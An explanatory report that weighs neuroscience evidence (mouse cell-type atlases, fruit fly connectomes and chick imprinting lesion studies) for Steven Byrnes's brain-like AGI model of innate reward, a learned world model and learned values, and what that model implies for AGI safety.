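# What evidence could confirm or refute the brain-based case for AGI design: innate reward, a learned world model and values attached to learned concepts

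## The three inferences and the safety conclusions that rest on them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a hypothetical AI system that could do everything people do with their minds, including carrying out projects that last years without anyone assigning each task. Nobody yet knows which algorithms would produce one. One approach is to ask what an AGI would be like if it learned and made decisions on the same principles as the human brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, takes this approach in a series of fifteen essays that he published in 2022 and last revised in January 2026.

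*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (Byrnes, 2026) sets out the current case. A brain-like AGI would have a reward function that its programmers write in advance, a world model that it learns from scratch, and desires that form around the concepts in that model. Each feature comes from an inference about the brain, and biologists can test claims about brains now, before anyone builds such an AGI.

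The case still depends on what kind of system becomes AGI. Byrnes doubts that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will grow into AGI, and he expects developers to end up with something closer to the brain's design. In a sympathetic account of his work in the magazine Asterisk, a researcher who proposed a related theory of the brain in 2016 concedes that Byrnes's model has little to offer AI safety if language models do turn out to be enough. Evidence from mice and babies can only bear on whether Byrnes is right about brains, so it cannot settle whether language models will be enough.

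This report refers often to five parts of the brain. The cortex, the folded outer sheet, handles most of perception, planning and language. The striatum, beneath it, helps select actions and learn their value. The amygdala is a cluster of cell groups important for fear and other emotional learning. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and sex. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing and many reflexes. Most dopamine neurons sit in the upper brainstem and send fibres to the striatum and cortex. Many of them fire in proportion to the *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal receives or newly expects and the reward it had predicted.

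### Two subsystems

Byrnes sorts these parts by whether they must learn before they can do anything useful for the animal. He thinks the cortex, the striatum, much of the amygdala, the hippocampus (which stores memories of places and events) and the cerebellum (which tunes movement, among other things) must, and he calls them the Learning Subsystem. The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain by volume and the cerebellum about another 10%, so on this view nearly all of the brain starts out useless. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth, and he calls it the Steering Subsystem.

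The Steering Subsystem controls some behaviour directly. For example, a mouse's brainstem has a detector for dark shapes expanding overhead, which often mean a bird of prey, and the detector is connected directly to circuits for running away. The Steering Subsystem also trains the rest of the brain by sending it reward and other teaching signals. Byrnes thinks squirrels and humans have broadly similar cortex and come to do different things with it largely because different events reward them. Similarly, programmers can train one algorithm to play either chess or Go by changing what counts as winning.

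Both jobs require senses that work before any learning, which would explain why mammals process the same input twice. Signals from the eye go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that detects motion and threats by fixed rules. Taste signals go to both the cortex and a relay in the lowest part of the brainstem.

The two subsystems differ in whether they learn from scratch. A subsystem learns from scratch if its outputs are useless to the organism at first and become useful only through learning within the organism's lifetime. Such a subsystem need not be a blank slate, because the genome can specify its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and the speed at which each region learns. Byrnes would still say that the cortex learns from scratch if it held 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places. Similarly, the connections in a convolutional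 image-recognition network start at random values, but its designer has built in the assumption that useful patterns are local and can appear anywhere in a picture.

The idea also doesn't imply that nurture matters more than nature. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches able to recognize good song but not knowing how to sing. It learns to sing by trial and error, and ends up with a song that any biologist would call innate. Plasticity, the capacity of neurons to change durably, is a different and much broader concept. The hypothalamus can store changing quantities without learning, much as a video game tracks a player's health.

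The definition is hard to apply to brains because they have no clear starting point for learning. A computer scientist initialises a network and then trains it, whereas a brain's neurons migrate, connect and lose connections while they are already active, and some learning may happen in the womb. Byrnes instead asks whether a program that did what the cortex does, for the same reasons, would look like a program that learns from scratch. The idea is clear enough, but nobody can run the experiment. The closest thing researchers can measure is whether the cortex produces useful output before the relevant experience, which is why so much of the evidence comes from very young animals.

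### What each inference rules out

A child who has never eaten cake tries a slice at a party. A week later, she asks for more.

The *reward inference* concerns what happens when the child bites into the cake. Sugar activates receptors on her tongue, and their signals reach the brainstem along a labelled line, a sensory pathway whose meaning is fixed by its receptor. Circuits there respond by triggering saliva, hormones and reward. Byrnes claims that all motivation traces back to reward and similar signals from circuits that the genome specifies. An innate drive is a circuit of this kind that makes some situation rewarding or aversive in itself. The inference is consistent with the child later wanting pocket money because it buys cake, but it rules out an ultimate motive with no innate source.

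Byrnes gives several reasons for believing this, and some are much stronger than others. He points to MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan. If its reward were always zero, he says, it would act at random for ever and never start pursuing justice. This is a sound point about reinforcement learning, which is driven by reward, but it establishes less about people, who might acquire aims in other ways. His evidence from rodents is more direct. Researchers have found small groups of hypothalamic cells that orchestrate parenting and sociality, as well as groups that orchestrate aggression, so the kinder motives do not seem to need a separate source in the cortex. He also appeals to Hume's law, the principle that statements about what is the case never entail a statement about what ought to be. He argues that a cortex that only predicted its inputs would learn a lot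 about what is the case but nothing about what ought to be. But Hume's law is about logical entailment, and a brain could acquire a motive without logically deriving it.

The *world-model inference* concerns what the child knows. Her concept of cake, along with her concepts of parties, plates and shops, comes from years in which her cortex predicted what she would see, hear and feel next and corrected itself when it was wrong. The genome contains no entry for any of them. Byrnes extends this to all knowledge in the cortex, and so the inference rules out useful cortical output before learning. (He does allow for small exceptions, perhaps some little cluster of cells that does its job without practice.)

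The *value inference* connects the taste with the concept. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. He guesses that there are hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and related structures. Each takes the current thought as input and forecasts one signal of the Steering Subsystem, such as the one for salivation, tears or goosebumps. An especially important one forecasts *valence*, how good or bad the thought is to the animal.

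The textbook version of such a predictor fits on one line. Write *c* for the pattern of activity in the cortex, *w* for a set of adjustable connection strengths and *y* for the innate signal that actually arrives. The forecast is *ŷ = w · c*, and after each event the connections change by

Δ*w* = *η* (*y* − *ŷ*) *c*

where *η* sets the speed of learning. Real neurons surely do something messier. Still, the formula makes it possible to follow the child through her week. At the first bite the forecast is low and the reward high, so every connection from an active part of the cortex grows stronger. If she was looking at a paper hat at the time, the hat gains some value too. The next hat comes without sugar, the error is negative, and the hat's connection weakens again. Cake goes on being followed by sugar and keeps its connection. From then on the mere thought of cake raises the forecast of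 something good.

How the thought leads to the request is less certain, and Byrnes says he has no rigorous model of it. He suggests that thoughts with high valence persist and thoughts with low valence give way to others. Planning to ask for cake predicts sugar better than daydreaming about it, so the plan tends to persist. The Steering Subsystem's response to the forecasts also depends on the state of the body, so a child with an upset stomach may find the idea of cake revolting.

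The value inference rules out the genome fixing a value on a concept that the individual has not yet learned. It allows an innate liking for sweetness, because sweetness has its own labelled line, but not an innate liking for cake in a child who has never encountered cake.

### Why the genome cannot address a learned concept

Cake is an easy case because receptors on the tongue detect the sugar that triggers the reward. Suppose the same child grows up to dread debt. No receptor detects debt, and many people have lived in societies without the concept. Could evolution have built in the dread directly, with a circuit that activates whenever a person thinks about owing money?

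Such a circuit would need input from the neurons that represent debt. The genome can use chemical markers to guide a growing nerve fibre towards a region or a type of cell. But if the concept is learned, which neurons represent it depends on the person's experience and on chance, so there is no fixed place to send the fibre. The formula above shows how Thought Assessors avoid this problem. The genome has to supply the signal *y* and the learning rule, but it doesn't have to specify which elements of *c* will matter.

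Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar argument in 2022, with fear of death as his main example. He compared the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees but must write the code before training, when the network has no concept of a tree yet. He answered the objection that concepts might settle in roughly the same place in everyone by pointing to people blind from birth, whose cortex develops a markedly different layout. A circuit wired to the place where sighted people store the concept of a person would miss it in blind people, who still care about others.

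Readers of the argument have raised two kinds of objection. One is that the genome can use a crude innate detector as a stand-in to train a finer one. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, and an innate detector of such things could train a much finer detector of its own mother. Asterisk describes a 2012 computational model of this sort by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, in which an innate detector responds when one object sets another moving and labels the probable cause as a hand. The system then uses hands to help work out where people are looking. The other objection is that animals had circuits for hunger, fear and mating long before they had much cortex, and that a cortex that learns to predict the states of the body will form concepts tied to those circuits from the start.

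Both objections are good, but neither requires giving up the three inferences. In each case, an innate signal trains the brain to value a learned concept, which is roughly what a Thought Assessor is for. The objections do show that the genome-access argument is narrower than it can sound. It argues against a direct connection from the genome to a learned concept, but leaves open how many such concepts evolution reaches indirectly.

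There is a supporting argument from quantity, which I find weaker than it looks at first.

A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, an essay that uses behaviour genetics to criticise a related theory of values, compares about 25,000 genes with roughly 100 trillion synapses. The commenter also guesses that the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe, and an adult's likes and desires millions or billions. This makes it very unlikely that the genome lists everything a person wants. But the genome could still contain a short list, which would matter a great deal if it included "other people".

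The argument also depends on the world-model inference. If the cortex came with a ready-made concept of a face, in a predictable place, the genome could attach a value to faces. The argument would then fail for faces but still hold for learned concepts such as debt. Evidence of built-in knowledge therefore has to be assessed separately for each concept.

### Safety conclusions A, B and C

*Conclusion A* is that an AGI's motives depend on the reward its designers write, and that concern for people does not arise by default. It rests partly on the reward inference. If every human motive has an innate source, then kindness has one too, and a machine without a counterpart to that source has no reason to be kind except when kindness serves its other goals. Conclusion A also requires that a system can be highly capable without social drives. Byrnes supports this premise with people who have strongly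 psychopathic traits, some of whom plan well and can answer questions about ethics correctly without being moved by the answers. The comparison is suggestive at best, because he relies partly on personal acquaintance and grants that such people have some social drives. Conclusion A also has some support that does not depend on neuroscience, since the point about MuZero would stand even if Byrnes were wrong about the hypothalamus.

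*Conclusion B* is that designers cannot point in advance to a goal that exists only as a learned concept, such as "cure Alzheimer's disease" or "act ethically". The system has no such concepts before training, and afterwards they are somewhere in an enormous unlabelled structure. This is the genome-access argument with programmers in place of the genome, and it depends on the world-model inference.

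The argument depends largely on the words "in advance", because a programmer, unlike the genome, can stop the machine, look inside and attach a value to what she finds. Byrnes supports research on reading trained networks but doubts that it will be enough. The system would have millions of entries, some of which may be impossible to describe, and it would keep changing as it learned. A firm that kept pausing its AGI for inspection might also lose to one that did not. Brain data will not resolve these concerns about engineering and competition.

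*Conclusion C*, the hopeful one, is that copying human social drives might give a machine good motives. It depends on the reward inference, since there must be innate drives to copy, and on the value inference, since a drive helps only if it attaches to the machine's learned concept of a person. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to work out how human brain circuits make that connection. The Asterisk account shares this hope but cautions that a method that steers a human brain might not steer a superintelligence. People with ordinary social drives also do terrible things, so even a faithful copy would not guarantee good motives.

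### Telling the inferences from their rivals

Byrnes says that his confidence in learning from scratch comes mostly from using it. He has assumed it for years while trying to explain one fact after another about brains and behaviour, and the explanations have gone well. That counts for something, but a believer in innate mental modules could report the same experience. An observation discriminates between two views only if it is more probable under one than under the other. For an observation *E*, the quantity that matters is the ratio

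*P*(*E* | inference) / *P*(*E* | rival)

and a ratio near one leaves the dispute where it was, however striking *E* may be. So each piece of evidence needs a named rival, and two of them cover most of the ground.

The rival to the world-model inference is the view that the cortex comes prewired with knowledge. Byrnes expects opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the mind contains many specialised innate modules, and from Joshua Tenenbaum and others who build computational models of cognition. In a more recent version, called "evolutionary pretraining", the newborn cortex is like a network that has already been trained once and only needs adjusting. If either version is right, the value inference is weakened too, because the genome could then attach values to the concepts it had installed.

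Newborns' tendency to turn towards faces is often cited as evidence for prewiring. By itself, it does little to distinguish that view from Byrnes's, because he also expects the behaviour, from face detectors in the brainstem. It favours one view over the other only when researchers identify which part of the brain is responsible or show that the baby had no chance to learn.

The rival to the reward inference is *motives acquired from culture or imitation*, the view that people can adopt aims from those around them with no innate drive behind those aims. Language models make this somewhat plausible, since they pick up humanlike behaviour largely by imitating text. Byrnes replies that this kind of imitation, in which observations turn directly into behaviour, is profoundly different from the way people copy one another and has no counterpart in biology. This claim about brains could be wrong,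 in which case conclusion A weakens for brain-like machines, and a good upbringing might do for an AGI what Byrnes thinks only a good reward function can do. He expects the effects of an AGI's "childhood" to fade once it has spent long enough learning in the real world.

Differences between cultures do not decide the matter, because both views predict that wants vary with upbringing. Even with an innate drive to be admired, a person will want cattle in one society and academic prizes in another. The hypothalamic cells for parenting in rodents are better evidence, though not decisive. The reward inference predicts them, but someone who thinks that human motives come from culture can accept the mouse findings and deny that they apply to humans. Someone who believes in prewired cortex can also accept them, having never denied that the hypothalamus has its own drives.

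The reward inference is also hard to test because an undiscovered drive can explain almost anything. Byrnes gives the example of an urge to do a silly dance in front of a mirror, and says nobody knows which innate circuits lie behind it. Some may, but if a defender can add a drive whenever a motive turns up without one, no motive can count against the inference. It becomes testable when someone specifies the drive and its trigger beforehand, then looks at an animal or machine in which the trigger has never occurred.

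## Cell types in the mouse brain and wiring in the fly brain

If the genome builds hundreds of separate drives and reflexes into the hypothalamus and brainstem but only learning machinery into the cortex, the cortex should probably have fewer types of neurons. Hundreds of distinct circuits would probably need many specialised types, whereas a learning algorithm could run on fewer types, repeated many times. Since 2023, biologists have had the data to check this in mice. In fruit flies, they have mapped the wiring of the whole brain, so they can also check which connections are the same in every animal.

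### Counting cell types

Nearly every cell in a mouse carries the same genes but uses only some of them. When a cell uses a gene, it makes RNA copies of that gene. *Single-cell RNA sequencing* counts those copies in each cell, and software sorts cells with similar counts into clusters, each of which is a candidate cell type.

Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, classified cells from the whole adult mouse brain by gene expression. They collected about 7 million cells from 317 animals, discarded damaged cells and debris, and sorted the remaining 4 million into 5,322 clusters, which they grouped into 338 broader subclasses. To locate each cluster, they also measured 500 genes in thin slices of one brain, where the cells were still in place. As a check, they tested a classifier on cells it had not seen in training, and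 its median accuracy was 87% for clusters and 98% for subclasses.

In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, a second team, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), sequenced about 4.4 million cell nuclei, rather than whole cells, from 92 places in the brain. They kept dividing clusters as long as at least three genes clearly distinguished the parts, and ended up with 4,998 clusters.

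In both atlases at least 97% of the clusters consist of neurons. Neurons make up only 46% of the cells in a mouse brain, as Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, found by imaging about 10 million cells. So neurons are far more varied than the brain's other cells, and some regions have far more kinds of them than others. These are the counts from Yao and colleagues:

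| Group of neurons | Subclasses | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas | 38 | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum and nearby areas | 52 | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and part of the amygdala | 73 | 1,404 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and habenula | 10 | 148 |
| Excitatory, dopamine and serotonin neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 84 | 1,431 |
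| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 75 | 1,040 |

Some subclasses appear in two rows, so the columns add up to more than the true totals. Even so, the hypothalamus row and the two midbrain and hindbrain rows hold about three quarters of all neuronal clusters, but most neurons are in the cortex and cerebellum. The cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas together take up 4 to 15 times as much space as any other major division of the brain, but have only a moderate number of cell types.

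Langlieb and colleagues measured diversity differently and got a similar ranking. For each small structure in the brain, they counted how many cell types it takes to account for 95% of the places where they could identify a cell. The midbrain ranked highest, followed by the hypothalamus and the two lower parts of the brainstem.

A single area of cortex contains many cell types. *Spatial transcriptomics in neuroscience*, a 2023 review, reports about 70 neuronal types in one region of the hypothalamus and 81 clusters in the motor cortex. Yao and colleagues found more clusters in single cortical areas than in many of the small structures of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex differs from the hypothalamus in that neighboring areas share most of their types, whereas each hypothalamic structure has its own.

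Cortical areas differ somewhat. One kind of excitatory neuron in the fourth layer makes up a third of all such neurons in the mouse's visual cortex but is missing from its prefrontal cortex. The idea that the cortex learns from scratch allows for such differences, but the claim that the cortex is the same everywhere is too strong.

Zhang and colleagues counted the cell subclasses among each cell's 50 nearest neighbours. By this measure, the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus were clearly more mixed than other regions, so their diversity doesn't come only from having many small compartments with one kind of cell in each.

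### How firm the counts are

Researchers have no agreed rule for when to stop splitting clusters. The two atlases have similar totals but divide some groups of neurons very differently. Yao and colleagues list about 67 clusters that release dopamine, 48 that release acetylcholine and 20 that release serotonin, while Langlieb and colleagues list 13, 102 and 25. Different rules for deciding which chemical a cluster releases presumably explain some of the gap, but any count of types depends partly on the researchers' choices.

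These choices matter most in the hypothalamus and brainstem, because the clusters there resemble one another more closely. Yao and colleagues found that fewer genes separate pairs of clusters within the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain than within the cortex, thalamus or cerebellum. They warn that some clusters may not be true cell types. A stricter rule would probably merge more clusters in the hypothalamus than in the cortex.

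The subclass column offers a rough check, because subclasses are much coarser than clusters. If fine splitting had produced the pattern, it should fade at that level, but the same three rows hold 232 of the 315 neuronal subclasses, again about three quarters.

Other problems could make the measured gap too small or too large. Large neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain often break when researchers separate the cells, so the atlas probably misses some types there, and the true gap may be wider. But Langlieb and colleagues point out that some clusters may reflect an adult animal's experiences rather than fixed cell types. If starvation changed a hypothalamic neuron's gene use, for example, software could count one type as two. Sequencing mice under different conditions would help show how often this happens.

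Yao and colleagues found 26 clusters whose cells came mostly or entirely from one sex. Most are in the hypothalamus, the hindbrain, part of the amygdala and the pallidum, a structure next to the striatum. This small result fits the idea of innate circuits well, because these regions are likely places to find circuits for mating and parenting if the genome builds them.

### A scaling law for cell types

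In February 2026 Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who had both worked on the second atlas, posted a theory to explain these counts in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The paper takes its two subsystems from Byrnes, and its acknowledgements credit him with inspiring the idea and helping during the writing, so Chen and Macosko did not reach his conclusion independently. The atlas data, however, do not depend on his theory.

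Chen and Macosko compare the number of neurons in a region with its number of neuron types, and they describe the relation as a power law. If *N* is the number of neurons and *T* the number of types, then

*T* = *k* · *N*ᵇ

where *k* is a constant. The exponent *b* determines how fast types multiply as neurons do. If *b* is 1, doubling the neurons doubles the types. If *b* is below 1, types grow more slowly than neurons, and if it is above 1 they grow faster. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope *b*:

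log *T* = log *k* + *b* · log *N*

Suppose one region has 100,000 neurons of 50 types, an average of 2,000 per type, and another has ten times as many neurons. With an exponent of 0.3, the larger region has about twice as many types (10^0.3 ≈ 2), or about 100 types with an average of 10,000 neurons each. With an exponent of 1.2, it has almost 16 times as many types, or about 790 types with an average of fewer than 1,300 neurons each.

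Those exponents are made up. The text of the preprint doesn't give the fitted values or their uncertainty. It reports that in the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, the number of cell types grows more slowly than the number of neurons, while in the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum it grows faster.

Chen and Macosko attribute the difference to what the regions do. A learning algorithm works for many subjects, so the cortex can grow by adding more of the same structure, much as engineers improve a neural network by adding units. This would also let evolution enlarge the cortex with few new genetic instructions. They compare the hypothalamus and brainstem to tax software, where every rule and exception needs its own code. Swallowing, for example, requires a circuit that contracts dozens of muscles in sequence and coordinates them with breathing to keep food out of the airway,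 and such a circuit is of little use for anything else.

The broad contrast between the cortex and the hypothalamus seems solid to me, since it is visible in both atlases without any curve fitting. The claim that types grow *faster* than neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem is much less certain, because it depends on how many neurons each region has, which nobody knows very accurately. The preprint takes its neuron counts from *A Cell Atlas for the Mouse Brain* (Erö, Gewaltig and colleagues, 2018), which reported that published counts existed for only about 4% of regions and often differed threefold. The 2018 paper estimated the rest with an algorithm that placed cells according to stained images of the brain. A 2022 follow-up, *A method to estimate the cellular composition of the mouse brain*, explains that the 2018 paper used only whole-brain totals from the literature to constrain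 its regional estimates.

A threefold error in a neuron count can change the conclusion. If one region has ten times the neurons and ten times the types of another, the exponent is exactly 1. Overestimating the larger region's neuron count threefold would lower the exponent to 0.68, and underestimating it threefold would raise it to 1.9. Random errors would partly cancel over many regions, but an error that affects one kind of region would not. This is a particular concern for densely packed tissue such as the cerebellum. Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities*, were still correcting estimates for the cerebellum in March 2026.

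The preprint compares regions within one species, so it shows that large regions of the mouse brain differ from small ones, but not what happens to a region as it grows over millions of years. Chen and Macosko think evolution keeps adding new dedicated cell types. Yao and colleagues instead suggest that the hypothalamus and brainstem have many such types because these regions are ancient and survival depends on them, and that those types have changed little. Atlases of several species, made with the same methods, could show which account is right.

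### From many cell types to reward

Even if the scaling law holds up, it isn't direct evidence about reward. The retina, for example, has dozens of distinct neuron types in precise circuits, many of which perform one specific computation, yet no one thinks the retina determines what an animal wants. Many neuron types in one region suggest that the genome has specified many particular circuits there, but those circuits might compute reward or they might control swallowing, breathing and posture.

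Nobody has worked out how many of the thousands of cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem do which job. To find out, researchers have to switch cells on and off. Chen and Macosko cite rodent experiments in which activating particular groups of cells produced thirst, itch, nausea or a feeling of breathlessness. These results are better evidence for innate drives than a count of cell types. But a mouse that drinks when a laser turns on some of its neurons might want water or might just be drinking by reflex. A stronger test is whether it will learn a new action, such as pressing a lever, to turn those neurons on or off.

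The cell counts are weak evidence for the reward inference. We would be about as likely to see them if humans also pick up motives from culture, since people would still need innate circuits for breathing and thirst.

The atlases give somewhat more support to the world-model inference. If the cortex contained many innate modules, each with its own specialised hardware, we might expect each module to have its own cell types. The atlases show mostly shared types, which is some evidence against such modules. But it isn't evidence against evolutionary pretraining, because a trained neural network has the same units as an untrained one and differs only in its connections. A cortex full of innate knowledge could therefore have exactly the cell types that the atlases found.

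The timing of the measurements also limits what they can rule out. Both teams used adult mice, roughly seven to ten weeks old, but much of the chemical signalling that guides growing nerve fibres happens earlier. A cortical neuron could use such a signal to find a specific partner and then stop making it, in which case an atlas of the adult brain would miss it.

Langlieb and colleagues also measured the activity of genes that neurons turn on after firing, some of which help to reshape synapses, the junctions between neurons. If the Learning Subsystem changes more than the rest of the brain, these genes should be most active there. They were most active in the cortex, olfactory bulb, striatum and amygdala, and least active in the medulla and parts of the cerebellum. This fits the prediction except for the cerebellum, which Byrnes counts among the learning regions. The mice had no particular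 task to learn, so this is a weak test at best.

Byrnes assigns much of the amygdala to the Learning Subsystem, but the atlas by Yao and colleagues shows that the cell types in its striatum-like part are very similar to those in the front of the hypothalamus. Some of the amygdala may therefore belong in the Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus.

### Where a smell goes in the fly

Knowledge absent from the cell types could still be in the wiring. The fruit fly is the best animal in which to look for it, because its brain is small enough for researchers to slice, photograph with an electron microscope and trace neuron by neuron. The resulting wiring diagram is called a *connectome*.

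A fly has about 50 kinds of smell receptor neuron. All the neurons of one kind send their fibres to the same small knot of tissue, a glomerulus, so every smell activates its own pattern of glomeruli. Other neurons carry this pattern to the lateral horn and the mushroom body. The lateral horn largely handles innate responses, such as avoiding the smell of harmful mould, and the mushroom body handles learned ones, such as avoiding a smell that came with an electric shock.

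The mushroom body on each side of the brain has about 2,000 Kenyon cells, each of which receives input from around seven glomeruli. If every cell drew seven different glomeruli at random from the 50, there would be

50! / (7! · 43!) ≈ 100 million

possible combinations. Two flies with 2,000 such cells each could form 4 million pairs, so on average they would share 0.04 exact matches. Usually there would be none. (Real Kenyon cells favour some glomeruli over others, so this is only a rough guide.)

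If the wiring is random, the genome can't connect "approach" in advance to the Kenyon cells that will respond to vinegar. This is a case of the genome-access argument that is small enough to check.

In 2013 Caron and colleagues traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells. Each cell combined glomeruli apparently at random, with no order by smell, anatomy or developmental origin. In 2022 Zheng and colleagues mapped these connections much more completely, using an electron-microscope scan of a whole fly brain, and found that glomeruli that respond mainly to food smells sent signals to the same Kenyon cells more often than chance would predict. The fibres from these glomeruli tend to end near one another, which makes it easier for one cell to connect to several of them.

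When Zheng and colleagues simulated the circuit, it was generally worse than a random one at telling smells apart, except when all the input came through the food-related channels. Evolution plausibly gave the fly a learning system biased towards the smells it most needs to learn about. Such a bias is also compatible with learning from scratch.

Still, the bias slightly expands what the genome could specify. If food smells tend to reach certain kinds of Kenyon cell, an innate signal could treat those kinds differently from the start. It might mark a smell as probably food, though it couldn't identify vinegar. Wiring that is neither random nor fixed therefore allows vague, statistical innate values, which the genome-access argument doesn't account for when it is stated as a flat impossibility.

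The fly also shows how a learned value can become attached to a pattern that the genome could not have predicted. If a fly tastes sugar while smelling something, certain neurons release dopamine in particular compartments of the mushroom body. The dopamine weakens the connections from recently active Kenyon cells to the output neurons there. Some output neurons make the fly tend to avoid a smell, so weakening their input makes the fly more likely to approach it next time.

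Asterisk notes that flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own part of the mushroom body, and suggests that this may be an ancient way of training many separate assessors. The anatomy fits the idea of many teaching signals rather than one, but it doesn't establish that each output predicts its own teaching signal, as a Thought Assessor is supposed to do. Testing that would require recording the outputs and their teaching signals while the fly learned.

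In 2021, Eschbach and colleagues studied how the learned and innate routes come together by mapping every neuron that receives signals directly from the mushroom body's output neurons in a fly larva. Several kinds also receive signals from the lateral horn. Some of these are excited by signals of positive value from either source and inhibited by signals of negative value from the mushroom body. The team tested two of them in living larvae and found that they track the combined value of a smell and influence whether the animal turns.

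A larva thus appears to weigh learned and innate values in common terms, which is broadly what the value inference requires. But its brain combines the two signals after computing each one, on the pathway to movement. In Byrnes's model, the learned forecast goes to the Steering Subsystem, which determines the response. The larva is therefore better evidence that learned and innate values work together than it is for his particular circuit.

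Flies and mammals have also evolved separately for more than 500 million years. The fly shows that evolution can build a brain with a fixed route and a learned route for the same sense, but it doesn't show that the cortex is like a mushroom body.

### Comparing one brain with another

With two connectomes, but not with one, researchers can partly distinguish wiring that the genome specifies from wiring that arose by chance or experience. If a connection between two particular types of neuron appears in every animal, the genome probably influenced it.

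Schlegel and colleagues made this comparison for the fly in 2024, using a map of one whole brain and a map of a large part of another. They could match nearly all the neurons in the partial map by shape. Strong connections usually appeared in both flies, while weak ones often appeared in only one. In the whole brain, the team could not reliably identify about a third of the cell types that researchers had proposed from the partial map. They therefore proposed testing a cell type by whether its members resemble cells in another fly's brain more than they resemble any other cells in their own.

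The two flies also had different numbers of Kenyon cells and different amounts of input to those cells, but the balance between excitation and inhibition was about the same in both. The genome seems to control this balance without fixing the exact number of cells or amount of input.

This kind of comparison could be a good test of Byrnes's theory in mammals. He should expect hypothalamic circuits to repeat closely from mouse to mouse. In the cortex, he should expect the overall plan to repeat, including the layers, the regions they connect to and the typical connections between cell types, but not the detailed pattern that encodes what the animal knows. If researchers found the same detailed cortical circuit for a particular object in mice with very different upbringings, that would seriously weaken his inference that the world model is learned.

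Either result would be hard to interpret. Shared wiring could come from shared experience, since laboratory mice live in nearly identical cages, and differences between mice could come from random variation in development rather than learning. A better study would compare genetically identical mice raised in different conditions, including some too young to have learned much. Researchers can match many neurons one to one between flies, but a mouse's cortex has thousands of nearly interchangeable copies of each type, so they would have to compare patterns of connection between groups of cells.

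### What a connectome leaves out

Even a perfect wiring diagram shows only where synapses are and how large they are at one moment, not how strong they were earlier or what made them change. Two brains with the same connections could follow different learning rules. In the cortex, a wiring diagram mostly shows what the animal has already learned, just as the weights of a trained neural network show the result of training but not the training procedure.

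Many signals also bypass the synapses. *Neuropeptides* are small proteins that neurons release and that can drift to cells with no direct connection to the sender. In the atlas by Langlieb and colleagues, 81% of cell types use at least one gene for a neuropeptide, and 92% have receptors for more than three. Drives are especially hard to infer from a wiring diagram because many of the hypothalamus's best-known signals, including oxytocin and vasopressin, are neuropeptides. Even for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, biologists still can't reliably work out behaviour from the wiring diagram they have had since 1986.

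Mouse connectomics has concentrated on the cortex. The best-known map, from the MICrONS project, covers about one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or roughly a five-hundredth of the brain. It contains more than 500 million synapses, and the researchers recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in the same tissue. Larger maps are difficult to make because people still have to find and correct the mistakes software makes when tracing neurons through the images.

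As of October 2026, there appears to be no comparable map of the mouse hypothalamus. Researchers have a catalogue of its cell types and more traditional studies that trace the connections of one cell group at a time. Those studies cover some circuits far better than others. Hunger, for example, gets a lot of attention because of obesity. Chen and Macosko describe the steering regions as still largely unmapped. Byrnes would like researchers to map the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex, because he thinks those regions contain the circuits behind human social drives.

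## Newborn chicks, newborn babies and animals without a cortex

Newborns do useful things that they have had little chance to learn. If the cortex starts out useless, some other part of the brain must produce these behaviours, and the behaviours should persist when researchers remove the part that learns. In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Brian McCabe, Mark Johnson and their colleagues in Cambridge tested this in domestic chicks.

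### What a chick loses and what it keeps

A newly hatched chick approaches the first conspicuous moving thing it sees, learns what it looks like and comes to prefer it to other things. Biologists call this *filial imprinting*. In nature the object is the mother hen. According to *The two-process theory of face processing* (Johnson, Senju and Tomalski, 2014), chicks in a laboratory will imprint on almost any moving object bigger than a matchbox. Experimenters often use a rotating red box.

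To measure imprinting, researchers let the chick choose between the familiar object and a new one, and record how much it tries to approach each:

preference score = 100 × (approach to the familiar object) / (total approach)

A score of 50 means no preference, and 100 means the chick approached only the familiar object. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) gives typical averages of about 85 for chicks that trained on a red box and then rested, and 56 for chicks whose sleep researchers disturbed soon after training, which is no evidence of imprinting.

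The Cambridge group studied a region of the chick brain called the *intermediate and medial mesopallium* (IMM, or IMHV in older papers). *Molecular mechanisms of memory in imprinting* reports that it makes up about 3% of the telencephalon, the large front division of the brain. It corresponds roughly to part of the mammalian cortex. The researchers destroyed the IMM on both sides in some chicks, damaged similar amounts of forebrain elsewhere in others, and left a third group intact. Chicks that lost the IMM before training never came to prefer the training object, and those that lost it within three hours after training lost the preference they had just acquired. Damage elsewhere had no significant effect.

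Chicks without an IMM could still learn which of two pedals to step on for a view of an attractive object, so they could evidently see, walk, learn and want to look at things. This counts against simpler explanations of the deficit, such as the surgery having left them weak, half blind or slow to learn anything.

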